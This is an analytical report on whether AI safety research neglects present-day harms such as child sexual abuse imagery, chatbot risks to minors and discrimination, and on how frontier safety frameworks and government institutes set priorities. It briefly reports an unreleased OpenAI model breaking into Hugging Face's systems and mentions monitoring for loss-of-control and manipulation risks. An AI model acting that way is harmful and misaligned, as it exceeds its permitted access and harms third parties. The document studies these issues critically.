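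A tester who gets an image model to produce CSAM has made CSAM, whereas a chatbot's advice on running a romance scam is usually legal to keep. UK law bans creating or possessing CSAM however it was made, and in December 2025 AISI described the ban as applying "in all contexts". A month earlier, Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote slightly more cautiously in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". Either way, developers could not directly check when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

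Many of the largest developers are American and have a similar problem. According to the IWF, US prosecutors can use federal CSAM laws against someone who produces AI imagery of a real child, and obscenity laws if the imagery is entirely synthetic. A defence in British law would not protect testers in the US from these charges.

The UK government announced its solution on 12 November 2025. It would authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models under strict conditions, with experts advising on how to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for CSAM, so the idea was less new than the announcement suggested. According to Hanson's letter, the amendment replaced that power with a broader one that also covers grooming advice, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. AISI says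 it helped shape the legislation.

The bill has since become law, and the relevant sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that would give authorised testers a defence, and to attach conditions and fees, but they do not make any test lawful by themselves. The Secretary of State appears not to have made any such regulations by early December 2026, so more than a year after the announcement, a British researcher whose test produces an abuse image probably still lacks the promised protection.

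Permission to test models would not oblige anyone to test them, either. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the IWF welcomed the testing power but asked for compulsory assessment before a system goes on sale. AISI also concedes that tests before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of models that people can download and run at home. Offenders adapt such models with small add-on files, some trained on pictures of particular children, and a company cannot control these additions however thoroughly it tested the original model. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum.

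### How much the law explains

The ban on making child abuse images is a good explanation for one gap in the published test results. AISI could publish fourteen models' scores on fraud, but it could not lawfully ask the same models for abuse images to measure how often they produced them.

It is a weaker explanation for the lack of other research on CSAM. Researchers can work with the police or the IWF to study how offenders obtain and alter models. They can measure how well developers remove known abuse images from training data, using the IWF's list of digital fingerprints of more than three million such images. They can also use lawful stand-ins. The IWF explains that a model that has learned the concepts of "child" and "sexual activity" can combine them unless safeguards prevent it, so researchers could test whether developers have kept all sexual content out of a model and how easily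 someone could put it back. AISI fairly calls the existing methods "indirect and imperfect", but researchers who study biological weapons also depend on indirect tests and have published a good deal.

The law explains almost none of the shortage of research on minors who use chatbots. Research ethics are a more serious obstacle. It would be hard to justify an experiment that assigned 13-year-olds to a chatbot designed to make them attached to it, and AISI recruited adults for its trials of persuasion and emotional reliance. Still, researchers can write test conversations in the voice of a teenager, or ask teenagers and their parents about chatbots they already use. A company can also analyse its records with software that hides individual chats, as Anthropic did in its study of Claude.

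### What benchmarks miss

Two papers from 2026 examine whether safety tests would have caught harms that people have reported. The larger, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,331 public reports of incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. Most came from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. For each incident, the researchers recorded the main harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the failure most directly involved.

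Harms to dignity and identity were the most common, with 475 cases, of which 316 involved sexualisation and 131 sexual exploitation. Psychological harms followed with 409 cases, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents, or 59%, to the way people or organisations had deployed, designed or governed a system, and 297 to misuse. They attributed only 196, or 15%, to the model's behaviour, such as errors and fabrications.

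Three of their cases show why a model might pass its tests and still be involved in serious harm:

- In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users could not protect them.
- A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI. A test that grades one answer at a time could miss such a gradual harm.
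- At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The error was ordinary, but nobody checked it before the police responded.

The paper's title overstates what the study shows, because Jiao and colleagues did not run any model or benchmark. They classified each incident by type of failure and inferred from that what tests would miss. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and they classified this as a deployment failure. A benchmark with prompts stating that the user was 13 might well have exposed the problem.

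The coders also agreed only moderately on the type of failure (0.67 on a scale that corrects for chance), and Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional. The coders had most trouble telling apart types within the same broad group, so the totals of 779 and 297 are probably more reliable than the finer divisions. The sources are a more basic limit, because news reports and court filings tend to cover sudden, shocking events. A girl who slowly stops seeing her friends because she prefers a chatbot is unlikely to appear in any incident database.

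*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) combined guidelines from three organisations, including the American Psychological Association, with about 90 relevant incidents, and sorted the risks into six categories. For the education category, Kong had a language model write five harmful requests based on each of 13 incidents. Kong then gave these 65 requests, along with 65 harmless ones, to three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's software for screening conversations with AI. The three versions caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful requests.

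The result is less alarming than it sounds because more than half of the requests were about cheating. One that all three filters missed was for the answers to science questions before an exam, which is unsurprising for filters built mainly to detect things like violence and crime. The study doesn't show how they would handle grooming or self-harm. Kong's broader criticism is more useful. Most safety benchmarks assume a general, usually adult, user, so a reply that is harmless to a 40-year-old may pass even if it would be bad for a child. The exceptions, including MinorBench and a benchmark that Jiao, Chen and others published in 2025, are few and recent.

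### Which kind of neglect

AISI's protocol, its work on the testing law and OpenAI's figures on self-harm show that AI safety researchers have not entirely neglected child safety. It is still easy to show that they have given it less attention than risks such as hacking. AISI has repeatedly measured how well models can hack, but its blog contains no comparable measurement of either harm to children. The incident studies don't change this much, because they come from universities and research institutes, not from the companies and government bodies that critics accuse of neglect.

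For CSAM, a modest published record from safety researchers seems defensible. The IWF, Thorn and the police already work on the problem, the most direct way to test models is still legally risky, and offenders can alter models after release. Another paper from a safety team might achieve little unless it addressed how to make downloadable models harder to alter, where AISI has relevant expertise. It is disappointing, though, that AISI's planned research has produced no visible results in a year.

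The case for proportional neglect is much stronger for minors who use chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of American teenagers use them. Safety teams test and adjust these same products, and only the companies have the conversation records that could show how often a chatbot fails a child. The companies may know much more than they have published, but unpublished findings don't help a parent or a court judge whether ChatGPT is safe for a 13-year-old.

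## Bias and discrimination

Bias, unlike chatbot flattery or faked abuse images, is already a main subject of another field, AI ethics. So if safety researchers have published little on bias, they may be neglecting it, or they may just be leaving it to people who know it better.

"Bias" covers at least three problems. Unequal treatment means a system reaches different decisions about people who differ only in something like age, sex or race. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 2.0 treated older people less favourably in hypothetical decisions about matters such as loans and housing. Unequal performance means a system works worse for one group than for another. For example, retraining a language model to avoid abusive language can make it worse at handling African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Demeaning portrayal means a system describes a group in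 stereotyped or insulting ways, as ChatGPT occasionally did when OpenAI's researchers had it write stories for users with different names.

A system can have one of these faults without the others. A recruitment model might write respectfully about women and still reject them more often than men. Silva and Oduro counted 883 ethics papers mainly about unfair decisions, 690 about stereotypes and other social bias, and only 205 about systems that work worse for some groups. Together, these papers made up 42% of all the ethics papers in their count.

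### Political slant is a separate matter

All three problems are forms of social bias, which puts people at a disadvantage because of a group they belong to. Political slant is different because it favours one set of opinions over another. A chatbot that writes a livelier speech for a tax cut than for a tax rise is politically slanted, but it does not treat anyone worse for being old or Black.

AI companies have recently given political bias more publicity than discrimination. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defined political bias and described a way to measure it. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the company used 500 prompts and found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness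 scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Fortune linked the companies' interest to the Trump administration's procurement rules and to the business risk of public accusations of bias.

These scores don't measure discrimination. A model could write equally good essays for conservatives and progressives and still give older people worse advice about loans. When a company says it has reduced bias, readers need to check which kind it measured.

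### How rarely safety papers mention race

Silva and Oduro's main evidence concerns race. Of their 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race in the abstract, and 6 of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. The other two discuss race at more length, but racial harm is not their main subject. One presents a method for interpreting image-generating models and applies it to bias, and the other uses Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss how to control very advanced AI. No safety abstract mentions Black or African-diaspora communities. By comparison, about 440 of the 4,226 ethics papers, roughly one in ten, mention race.

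The two researchers also identified 254 papers, from any field, in which race was a central or substantial topic, and recorded the vocabulary each abstract used for the harm. Of these abstracts, 245 used only ethics terms, such as "bias" and "fairness", and six used neither ethics nor safety terms. Only three used safety terms, alone or mixed with ethics terms.

Part of this follows from the study's narrow definition of safety, under which most work on social bias in language models counts as ethics. A paper on such bias counts as safety only if it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models, for example by testing their guardrails. This rule explains why 252 of the 254 race-focused papers count as ethics, and it largely explains why no safety paper makes race its central topic. Silva and Oduro therefore base their argument on three other measures: how often safety papers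 mention race at all, which words authors use for racial harm, and where they publish work on race.

How often safety papers mention race depends partly on the definition of a safety paper, because the rules had already excluded the papers most likely to mention it. But even a passing mention counted, and a team testing a chatbot for harmful output could easily have reported in its abstract that the chatbot insulted some racial groups more than others. None of the 91 papers on "harm and trustworthiness evaluations", a category that covers biased and unfair outputs, treats race as a central or substantial topic. The definition explains much less of that absence, so this zero is probably the critics' best single number on race.

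The vocabulary measure doesn't depend on how the study classified each paper, but it reveals less than it seems to, because a safety researcher writing about bias would also use the ordinary word "bias". The figure of 3 in 254 shows that authors seldom call racial harm a safety problem, but not who those authors are or where they work.

The plainest evidence is where the papers appeared. Three specialist ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 139 of these 254. Language-processing conferences published 85. The four big machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published only 30, so someone who attends only those four would hardly ever come across research on race.

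None of this shows that safety research has crowded out research on race. Race-focused ethics papers increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from about 0.24% to 0.34% of all papers accepted by the ten conferences. Ethics researchers also do not often specify which groups they are studying. More than half of the race-focused papers refer only to racial or ethnic minorities in general, and fewer than 2% of ethics abstracts name Black communities. That last figure is slightly too low because human checkers found a few papers that the study's model had missed, but correcting it would not change the conclusion.

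### Did the companies lose interest?

Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, which comes closer to identifying the researchers critics have in mind. They concluded that companies had paid less attention to bias as they raced to sell their models, and that only academic researchers now studied it. They blamed commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first. They also argued that companies had begun to treat bias as a trait of a model's personality, to be corrected before release, when they should look for statistical patterns in how a product treats people once it is on sale.

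A decline is plausible, but "only" is too strong. OpenAI published a large study of fairness in ChatGPT in October 2024, well within the period that Strauss and colleagues covered. Several of their choices would also hide company work on bias. They gave each paper a single category, so a paper on training a model to avoid stereotypes might count as alignment. Their chart of paper numbers omits any category with fewer than ten papers. Anthropic and OpenAI each had just over 60 papers in the sample after adjusting for shared authorship, so either company could have published half a dozen papers on bias that the chart would not show. They also excluded system cards, where companies report their routine bias tests.

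### What the companies have measured

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), an early company study of unequal treatment, tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether someone should get financing or housing. A language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 135 versions of each decision, or 9,450 prompts in total. Because nothing else in the prompt changed between versions, they could attribute consistent differences in the model's answers to those details.

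Without any correction, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people. A study that had looked only for harm to racial minorities would have missed the age effect. Adding suitable instructions to the prompt reduced discrimination both for and against these groups. This is easy to do, but it protects an applicant only if the bank or landlord using the model includes the instructions. The study also used invented decisions, so it measured what a model might do to applicants, not what had happened to any.

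Anthropic published this study under the heading "Societal Impacts", which it keeps separate from alignment. The study is a clear counterexample to the charge if "safety researchers" means everyone at a company known for safety. If the term means only the people who study misalignment and loss of control, the study mostly shows that others at their company worked on discrimination.

A year later, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examined "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person typing. Most earlier work had concerned institutions that use AI to judge other people, such as job applicants. The researchers took identical requests and changed only the user's name, for instance from John to Amanda. They used GPT-4o to compare the two replies and assess whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. They also used it to analyse patterns across millions of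 real ChatGPT requests, so that they did not have to read private chats. The full report covers two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) found that the quality of a chatbot's answers did not depend on the user's name. Differences between the answers given to different names reflected a harmful stereotype in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. Requests to write a story produced stereotypes most often. Users with female-associated names also got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often. No individual user would notice this, but simpler answers about pensions, for example, could matter if millions of women received them.

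The results for race are weaker than those for gender. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race. GPT-4o also detected fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. ChatGPT may produce fewer of them, or GPT-4o may be worse at recognising them. It is unclear from the study which is true, so a critic concerned mainly with racism could reasonably discount the low rate.

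Lilian Weng, one of the study's ten authors, was a senior safety leader at OpenAI at the time, so it is easier to call this safety researchers' work than Anthropic's study. Eloundou and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, one of the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro counted. It would almost certainly be an ethics paper under their rules, so it would add to a count suggesting that safety staff don't work on bias, even though it can be cited as evidence that they do.

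### Bias tests become routine

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had added the name test to its standard evaluations, and it seems to have kept using it. The bias chapter in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 consists of a first-person fairness test and takes up less than a page. The overview in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch. They include hacking ability, resistance to jailbreaks and protection for users under 18, but not social bias.

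Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, includes separate tests of political slant and social bias. The political test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides on 150 topics, and another Claude model grades the responses. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

To test for social bias, Anthropic used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which outside researchers published in 2021. It consists of short stories with questions about them. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to say which one was forgetful. The first version gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the 78-year-old is relying on a stereotype. A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old.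 The test covers race, gender, disability and social class as well as age.

Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but only 89.9% of those where the text supplied the answer. Its bias score, which is positive when mistakes lean towards stereotypes and negative when they lean away from them, was 0.03% for the ambiguous questions and −0.91% for the others. The small negative score means that the model was slightly too cautious, as it was more reluctant to give a correct answer when that answer would confirm a stereotype.

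This is a good result on an easy test. Mythos 5 had already scored 99.9% on the ambiguous questions, so those questions can hardly detect further improvement. They are also weak evidence of how a model behaves when a manager gives it 200 job applications and asks for a shortlist. Anthropic's 2023 study, which systematically varied an applicant's details, comes closer to that situation.

Anthropic puts the benchmark in its chapter on safeguards, together with child safety and self-harm, which suggests that staff responsible for safety now treat it as a routine check. The benchmark fills less than three pages of a document more than 200 pages long, while the assessment of the model's welfare fills 27. Page counts are a crude guide to effort, but this card gives little evidence that discrimination was among the company's main research interests.

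### If another field studies bias, does safety need to?

Safety researchers could reply that another field studies bias, so it makes sense for them to work on something else, just as heart surgeons leave skin disease to dermatologists. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on several premises, some sounder than others.

This argument first assumes that AI ethics researchers have the subject covered. Silva and Oduro's count supports this well, since they found almost as many ethics papers on fairness and discrimination (1,778) as papers in all of safety. But outsiders can't do every kind of study. The study of names in real chats, for example, required access to OpenAI's records. The person with that access doesn't have to be a safety researcher, though, and a company with a strong societal-impacts team could fairly say that it had covered the gap.

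The reply also assumes that safety researchers do more good by sticking to their own problems. This is plausible for someone who tests whether a model is scheming against its developers, because very few conference papers are about that. It is less plausible for the much larger number who work on general methods, because they could often test their techniques on racial or age bias with little extra work, much as the image-model paper applied its method to bias.

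The weakest premise is that safety work leaves bias unchanged. According to Silva and Oduro, papers published between 2020 and 2025 found that detoxification (retraining a model to avoid abusive language), filters for toxic or hateful text, and alignment training can all harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. For instance, a filter learns from text that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. If those people mistake features of a dialect for rudeness, the filter learns to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

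A developer who publishes only a filter's overall error rate can miss the harm it does to one group. Suppose that one harmless message in ten is in African American English, and that a filter wrongly blocks 11% of those but only 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is only 2%, but speakers of the dialect have harmless messages blocked eleven times as often as everyone else.

Silva and Oduro somewhat overstate the connection when they call these measures safety's own interventions. Hate-speech filters are also a standard tool for moderating social media, and many of the people who build them have nothing to do with the AI safety community. The two researchers also don't say how large the effects were. The finding about alignment training is harder to dismiss, because such training is the main topic of 18% of the safety papers in their count. If it makes chatbots worse for some speakers,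 safety researchers are helping to cause unequal performance and can't treat it as someone else's responsibility.

A possible defense, that ethics researchers will discover such side effects and tell their colleagues in safety, depends on communication between the two fields, and few of their members write papers together. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study appeared at the ethics conferences, and fewer than 9% of safety abstracts used any ethics vocabulary. Safety researchers could still have found the warnings without personal contact, because several of the papers on filters and training appeared at large mainstream conferences where safety researchers also publish.

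The division of labour is therefore a fair answer to a critic who wants safety researchers to study racism in hiring or housing. But a team that builds a filter is still responsible for finding out whom it wrongly blocks. The team could run harmless messages in several dialects through the filter and publish the error rate for each, with a linguist's help if nobody on the team knows the dialects well enough.

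## What safety institutions put first

A list of publications shows what safety researchers have studied, but an institution's agenda determines which results can delay a product, which tests staff repeat before each launch, and whom the institution hires. OpenAI, for example, published a large study of how ChatGPT treats users with different names, but its main safety framework has no rule that would hold back a model for failing the same test. Silva and Oduro argue that agendas also shape later research, because frameworks influence which tests people build, and those tests influence which research gets funded and published.

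### How a capability threshold works

The most explicit agendas are the companies' frontier safety frameworks. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company first decides which abilities of its models to track. An ability has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm.
- Testers can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, meaning that thousands of people would die or suffer grave injury, or that the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
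- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas met these criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon. It can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

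OpenAI's staff test each model against these thresholds. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards are good enough. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them.

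OpenAI acted on the hacking threshold in August 2026 without waiting for proof that a model had reached it. After testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it began monitoring all use of Astra with software tools, paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

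The threshold was only part of the reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Still, the case shows how much an agenda can matter, because OpenAI delayed some of its most valuable work partly over something a model might be able to do. In November it was still holding back models that needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

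### Why gradual harms rarely qualify

Suppose a chatbot gives older people worse financial advice than younger people, costing a million of them $10,000 each. The total loss of $10 billion is far below hundreds of billions. Human advisers were giving older customers bad advice long before 2021, so the harm isn't new. It also builds up over many conversations, and the company could correct the model and pay compensation. Testers could measure the harm, but it would fail at least three of the five criteria.

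Emotional dependence poses similar difficulties and is also harder to measure before a launch. In the four-week trial by AISI and Oxford, users' sadness at losing their AI companion rose mainly in the last week, so a company that tests a new model for a few days would miss such an effect.

Safety institutions have good reason to treat sudden harms differently. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but nobody could recall a virus once it was released. Thresholds are meant for dangers too severe to learn about by making mistakes. This reasoning holds only if somebody looks for the slower harms after release and has a rule for when to act. OpenAI's framework has no such rule for discrimination or dependence.

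Suicide is the most awkward case for these criteria, because a death is irreversible even if the conversations leading up to it lasted for months. OpenAI estimates that about a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT contributed to the death or grave injury of one in 500 of them, the total would be about 2,000, which is severe by the company's definition. Nobody has shown that the effect is close to that large, and ChatGPT may well help some of these users. But the example suggests that harms to individuals can in principle add up to the scale of a catastrophe even when they don't look like one.

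The companies can fairly reply that a framework is only one of their safety policies. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers less severe harms, and Google DeepMind says much the same. A company can also block a launch over a model's behaviour without a formal threshold. The flattering GPT-4o update came out ten days after OpenAI published its framework, and none of the three tracked categories would have stopped it. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons not to release a model. That promise matters for present-day harm, but without a published threshold outsiders can't tell how much flattery would stop a release.

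### What twelve companies chose to cover

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December of that year and lists the threats each one covers. The following totals come from counting the entries in that list.

| Threat | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
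|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Hacking | 10, or 11 with Cohere's entry on malware |
| AI that automates AI research, acts autonomously or escapes control | 8 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 (Google DeepMind and NVIDIA) |
| Discrimination | 2 (Cohere and NVIDIA) |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 (Cohere) |
| Emotional dependence | 0 |

This strongly supports the agenda claim. Competing companies have settled on much the same short list of harms, and except for hacking, those harms have hardly happened yet.

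Cohere's and NVIDIA's are the only two of the twelve frameworks that mention discrimination. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine say when the company would halt a release, but these two do neither, according to METR's comparison. They therefore don't say how much discrimination would stop either company from releasing a model.

NVIDIA, which mainly makes chips but also publishes AI models, shows in detail how a scoring system can work against gradual harms. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, list "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards that very capable models might present. The company gives each hazard a score of up to 64:

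risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

An instantaneous hazard gets 2 points for speed of onset, and a gradual or cumulative one gets 0.5. If a sudden hazard and a gradual one are both very likely (4 points), permanent (2), hard to detect (1) and uniform in where they occur (1), the sudden one scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 32 and the gradual one scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. The formula does not include the number of people affected, so a gradual hazard does not score higher for harming more people.

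Silva and Oduro write that discrimination at scale leads to a compulsory review by NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. According to NVIDIA's own text, the review depends on the type of model. Any frontier model falls into the highest of five risk classes and needs a committee's approval, whether or not anyone has found discrimination, though NVIDIA says it is not currently developing such models. A simple model for financial services could fall into the second-lowest class, where engineers only have to document their test results. If that model were biased against some borrowers, the committee might never learn of it.

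The risks that safety institutions put first may still be poorly controlled. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve company frameworks for managing these risks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or judge whether it had kept its word. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score only 54%.

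### How persuasion left one framework and manipulation entered another

OpenAI's earlier framework tracked persuasion as a risk, and recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would instead handle persuasion through measures including its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

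Those investigations have exposed real influence operations, so OpenAI did not abandon the subject. But under the framework, a high persuasion score could no longer delay a release. Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators.

Some people who worry about catastrophe also disliked the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even on OpenAI's secondary list of risks to research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was pleased with the update overall but criticised a different cut, the end of required tests for models that had received additional specialised training. These are only two people, but a company's framework reflects what its executives approved, and safety researchers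 may have wanted something broader.

The subject of manipulation returned in May 2026 with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers hacking, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls manipulation "exploratory" and describes no tiers of ability for it, though it describes three for each of the other risks. It also does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm from manipulation would be.

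OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand for many of these risks. That is plausible for influence operations, because one persuasive post looks harmless until investigators find 500 fake accounts repeating it. But if OpenAI relies on monitoring after release, it is hard to see how a model's ability to manipulate people could ever stop a launch.

This document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The older people in the example above would together lose ten times that amount, but a million separate conversations probably wouldn't count as a single incident.

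CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI also revised its Model Spec in October 2026, making human agency one of five core values, so models should help users make their own decisions. That value is relevant to both manipulation and dependence. OpenAI admitted that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. An earlier alert prompts staff to assess how close the model is and to prepare a response. If they decide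 it is still far from the threshold, they may simply move the alert.

Google DeepMind has tested models including Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold, and the same concern led to its nine experiments on manipulation. Yet the company describes the threshold as exploratory. It recommends the same level of protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that could help with weapons or hacking, but argues against anything more expensive, partly because of the "lower velocity" of the harm.

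The 2026 version also adds a lower type of threshold, for harm that would be significant but not severe. So far Google DeepMind has applied it to weapons and to models that might undermine human control, though the company says it may extend the threshold to other risks. A similar threshold for discrimination could, for example, require a delay whenever a model's error rate was higher for one racial group than for another by a set amount. Someone would have to choose the amount and the tasks to test, but companies already make comparable judgements when they decide how much help with biology is too much.

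### Ministers changed the institutes' names and priorities

Governments set the agendas of their own institutes more directly. The British government decided to take bias and freedom of speech out of AISI's focus, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change along with the institute's new name in February 2025. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

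The announcement ruled out one present-day harm and gave official priority to two others. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, published that May, was also broader than its new name suggests. It covered hacking, dual-use science, autonomous systems, criminal misuse, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), also from the institute, has a similar mix. Its chapter on effects on society, including emotional support from AI and political persuasion, is about eight pages long, compared with about five for loss of control and eleven for chemistry, biology and hacking combined.

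It is unclear how far AISI's researchers agreed with the decision about bias. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both had reasons to play down the change. The institute had reported biased outputs among its early test results in February 2024, so bias had once been part of its work. But no post title on its blog mentions bias, even before the renaming. Four of its five posts labelled "Human Influence" appeared after the renaming, so the change does not seem to have discouraged research on flattery and persuasion.

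The American change was more openly political. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The risks it now prioritized included hacking and biological and chemical weapons. By July 2026 CAISI and AISI were jointly testing the Chinese model Kimi K3 for hacking ability.

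Both institutes are good evidence that governments have given discrimination a low priority, but weak evidence that safety researchers wanted this. The American instructions dropped the word "safety" along with "fairness", which would be surprising if the safety community had written them. A critic could still fairly ask why so few safety researchers publicly protested the loss of bias research. They may have been relieved that testing for weapons and hacking survived at all.

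### A count of AISI's blog posts

Statements of priorities are easy to write, so AISI's choice of blog topics is a useful check on them. The blog carried 48 posts between 4 December 2025 and 26 October 2026, and nothing newer by 25 November. Each post appears once in the table below, under the main subject of its title and short summary. Posts on tools, partnerships or testing in general go in the last row, even if they mention a particular risk.

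| Main subject | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, sycophancy, fraud, CSAM, voice AI, disclosure of identity, work | 7 | 15% |
| Hacking and defence against it | 9 | 19% |
| Biology and chemistry | 2 | 4% |
| Misbehaving agents, sabotage, alignment and oversight | 13 | 27% |
| Jailbreaks in general | 1 | 2% |
| Tools, testing methods, partnerships and institutional news | 16 | 33% |

None of the 48 posts is about bias or discrimination. Seven deal with the effects of AI on ordinary people, but that count is fairly generous. The post on work describes a study of how much AI increases productivity, which is mostly a benefit. The one on voice AI announces a partnership with the company ElevenLabs. The persuasion study measured how well models persuade when researchers tell them to, and the identity benchmark tests whether chatbots admit to being machines. Under a stricter rule that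 counts only posts about harms people already suffer, three posts (6%) remain, on sycophancy, fraud and CSAM.

The choice of how to classify hacking changes the result more than any other decision. Counting it as a present-day harm raises the number of posts about such harms from seven to 16, or a third of all posts. If we also leave out the 16 general posts, which aren't about any particular harm, posts about present-day harms make up half of the remaining 32.

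There is a good case for counting AISI's nine cybersecurity posts as work on present-day harm, because criminals used AI to steal millions of people's data in 2026. But seven of the posts measure how well models can attack computer systems in tests, and the other two are about using AI for defence. None is mainly about the victims. It seems reasonable to describe the posts as research on a present-day harm, done mainly to track how fast the danger is growing. AISI gives a third of its posts to present-day harm if these nine are included and 15% if they aren't, and either count is defensible.

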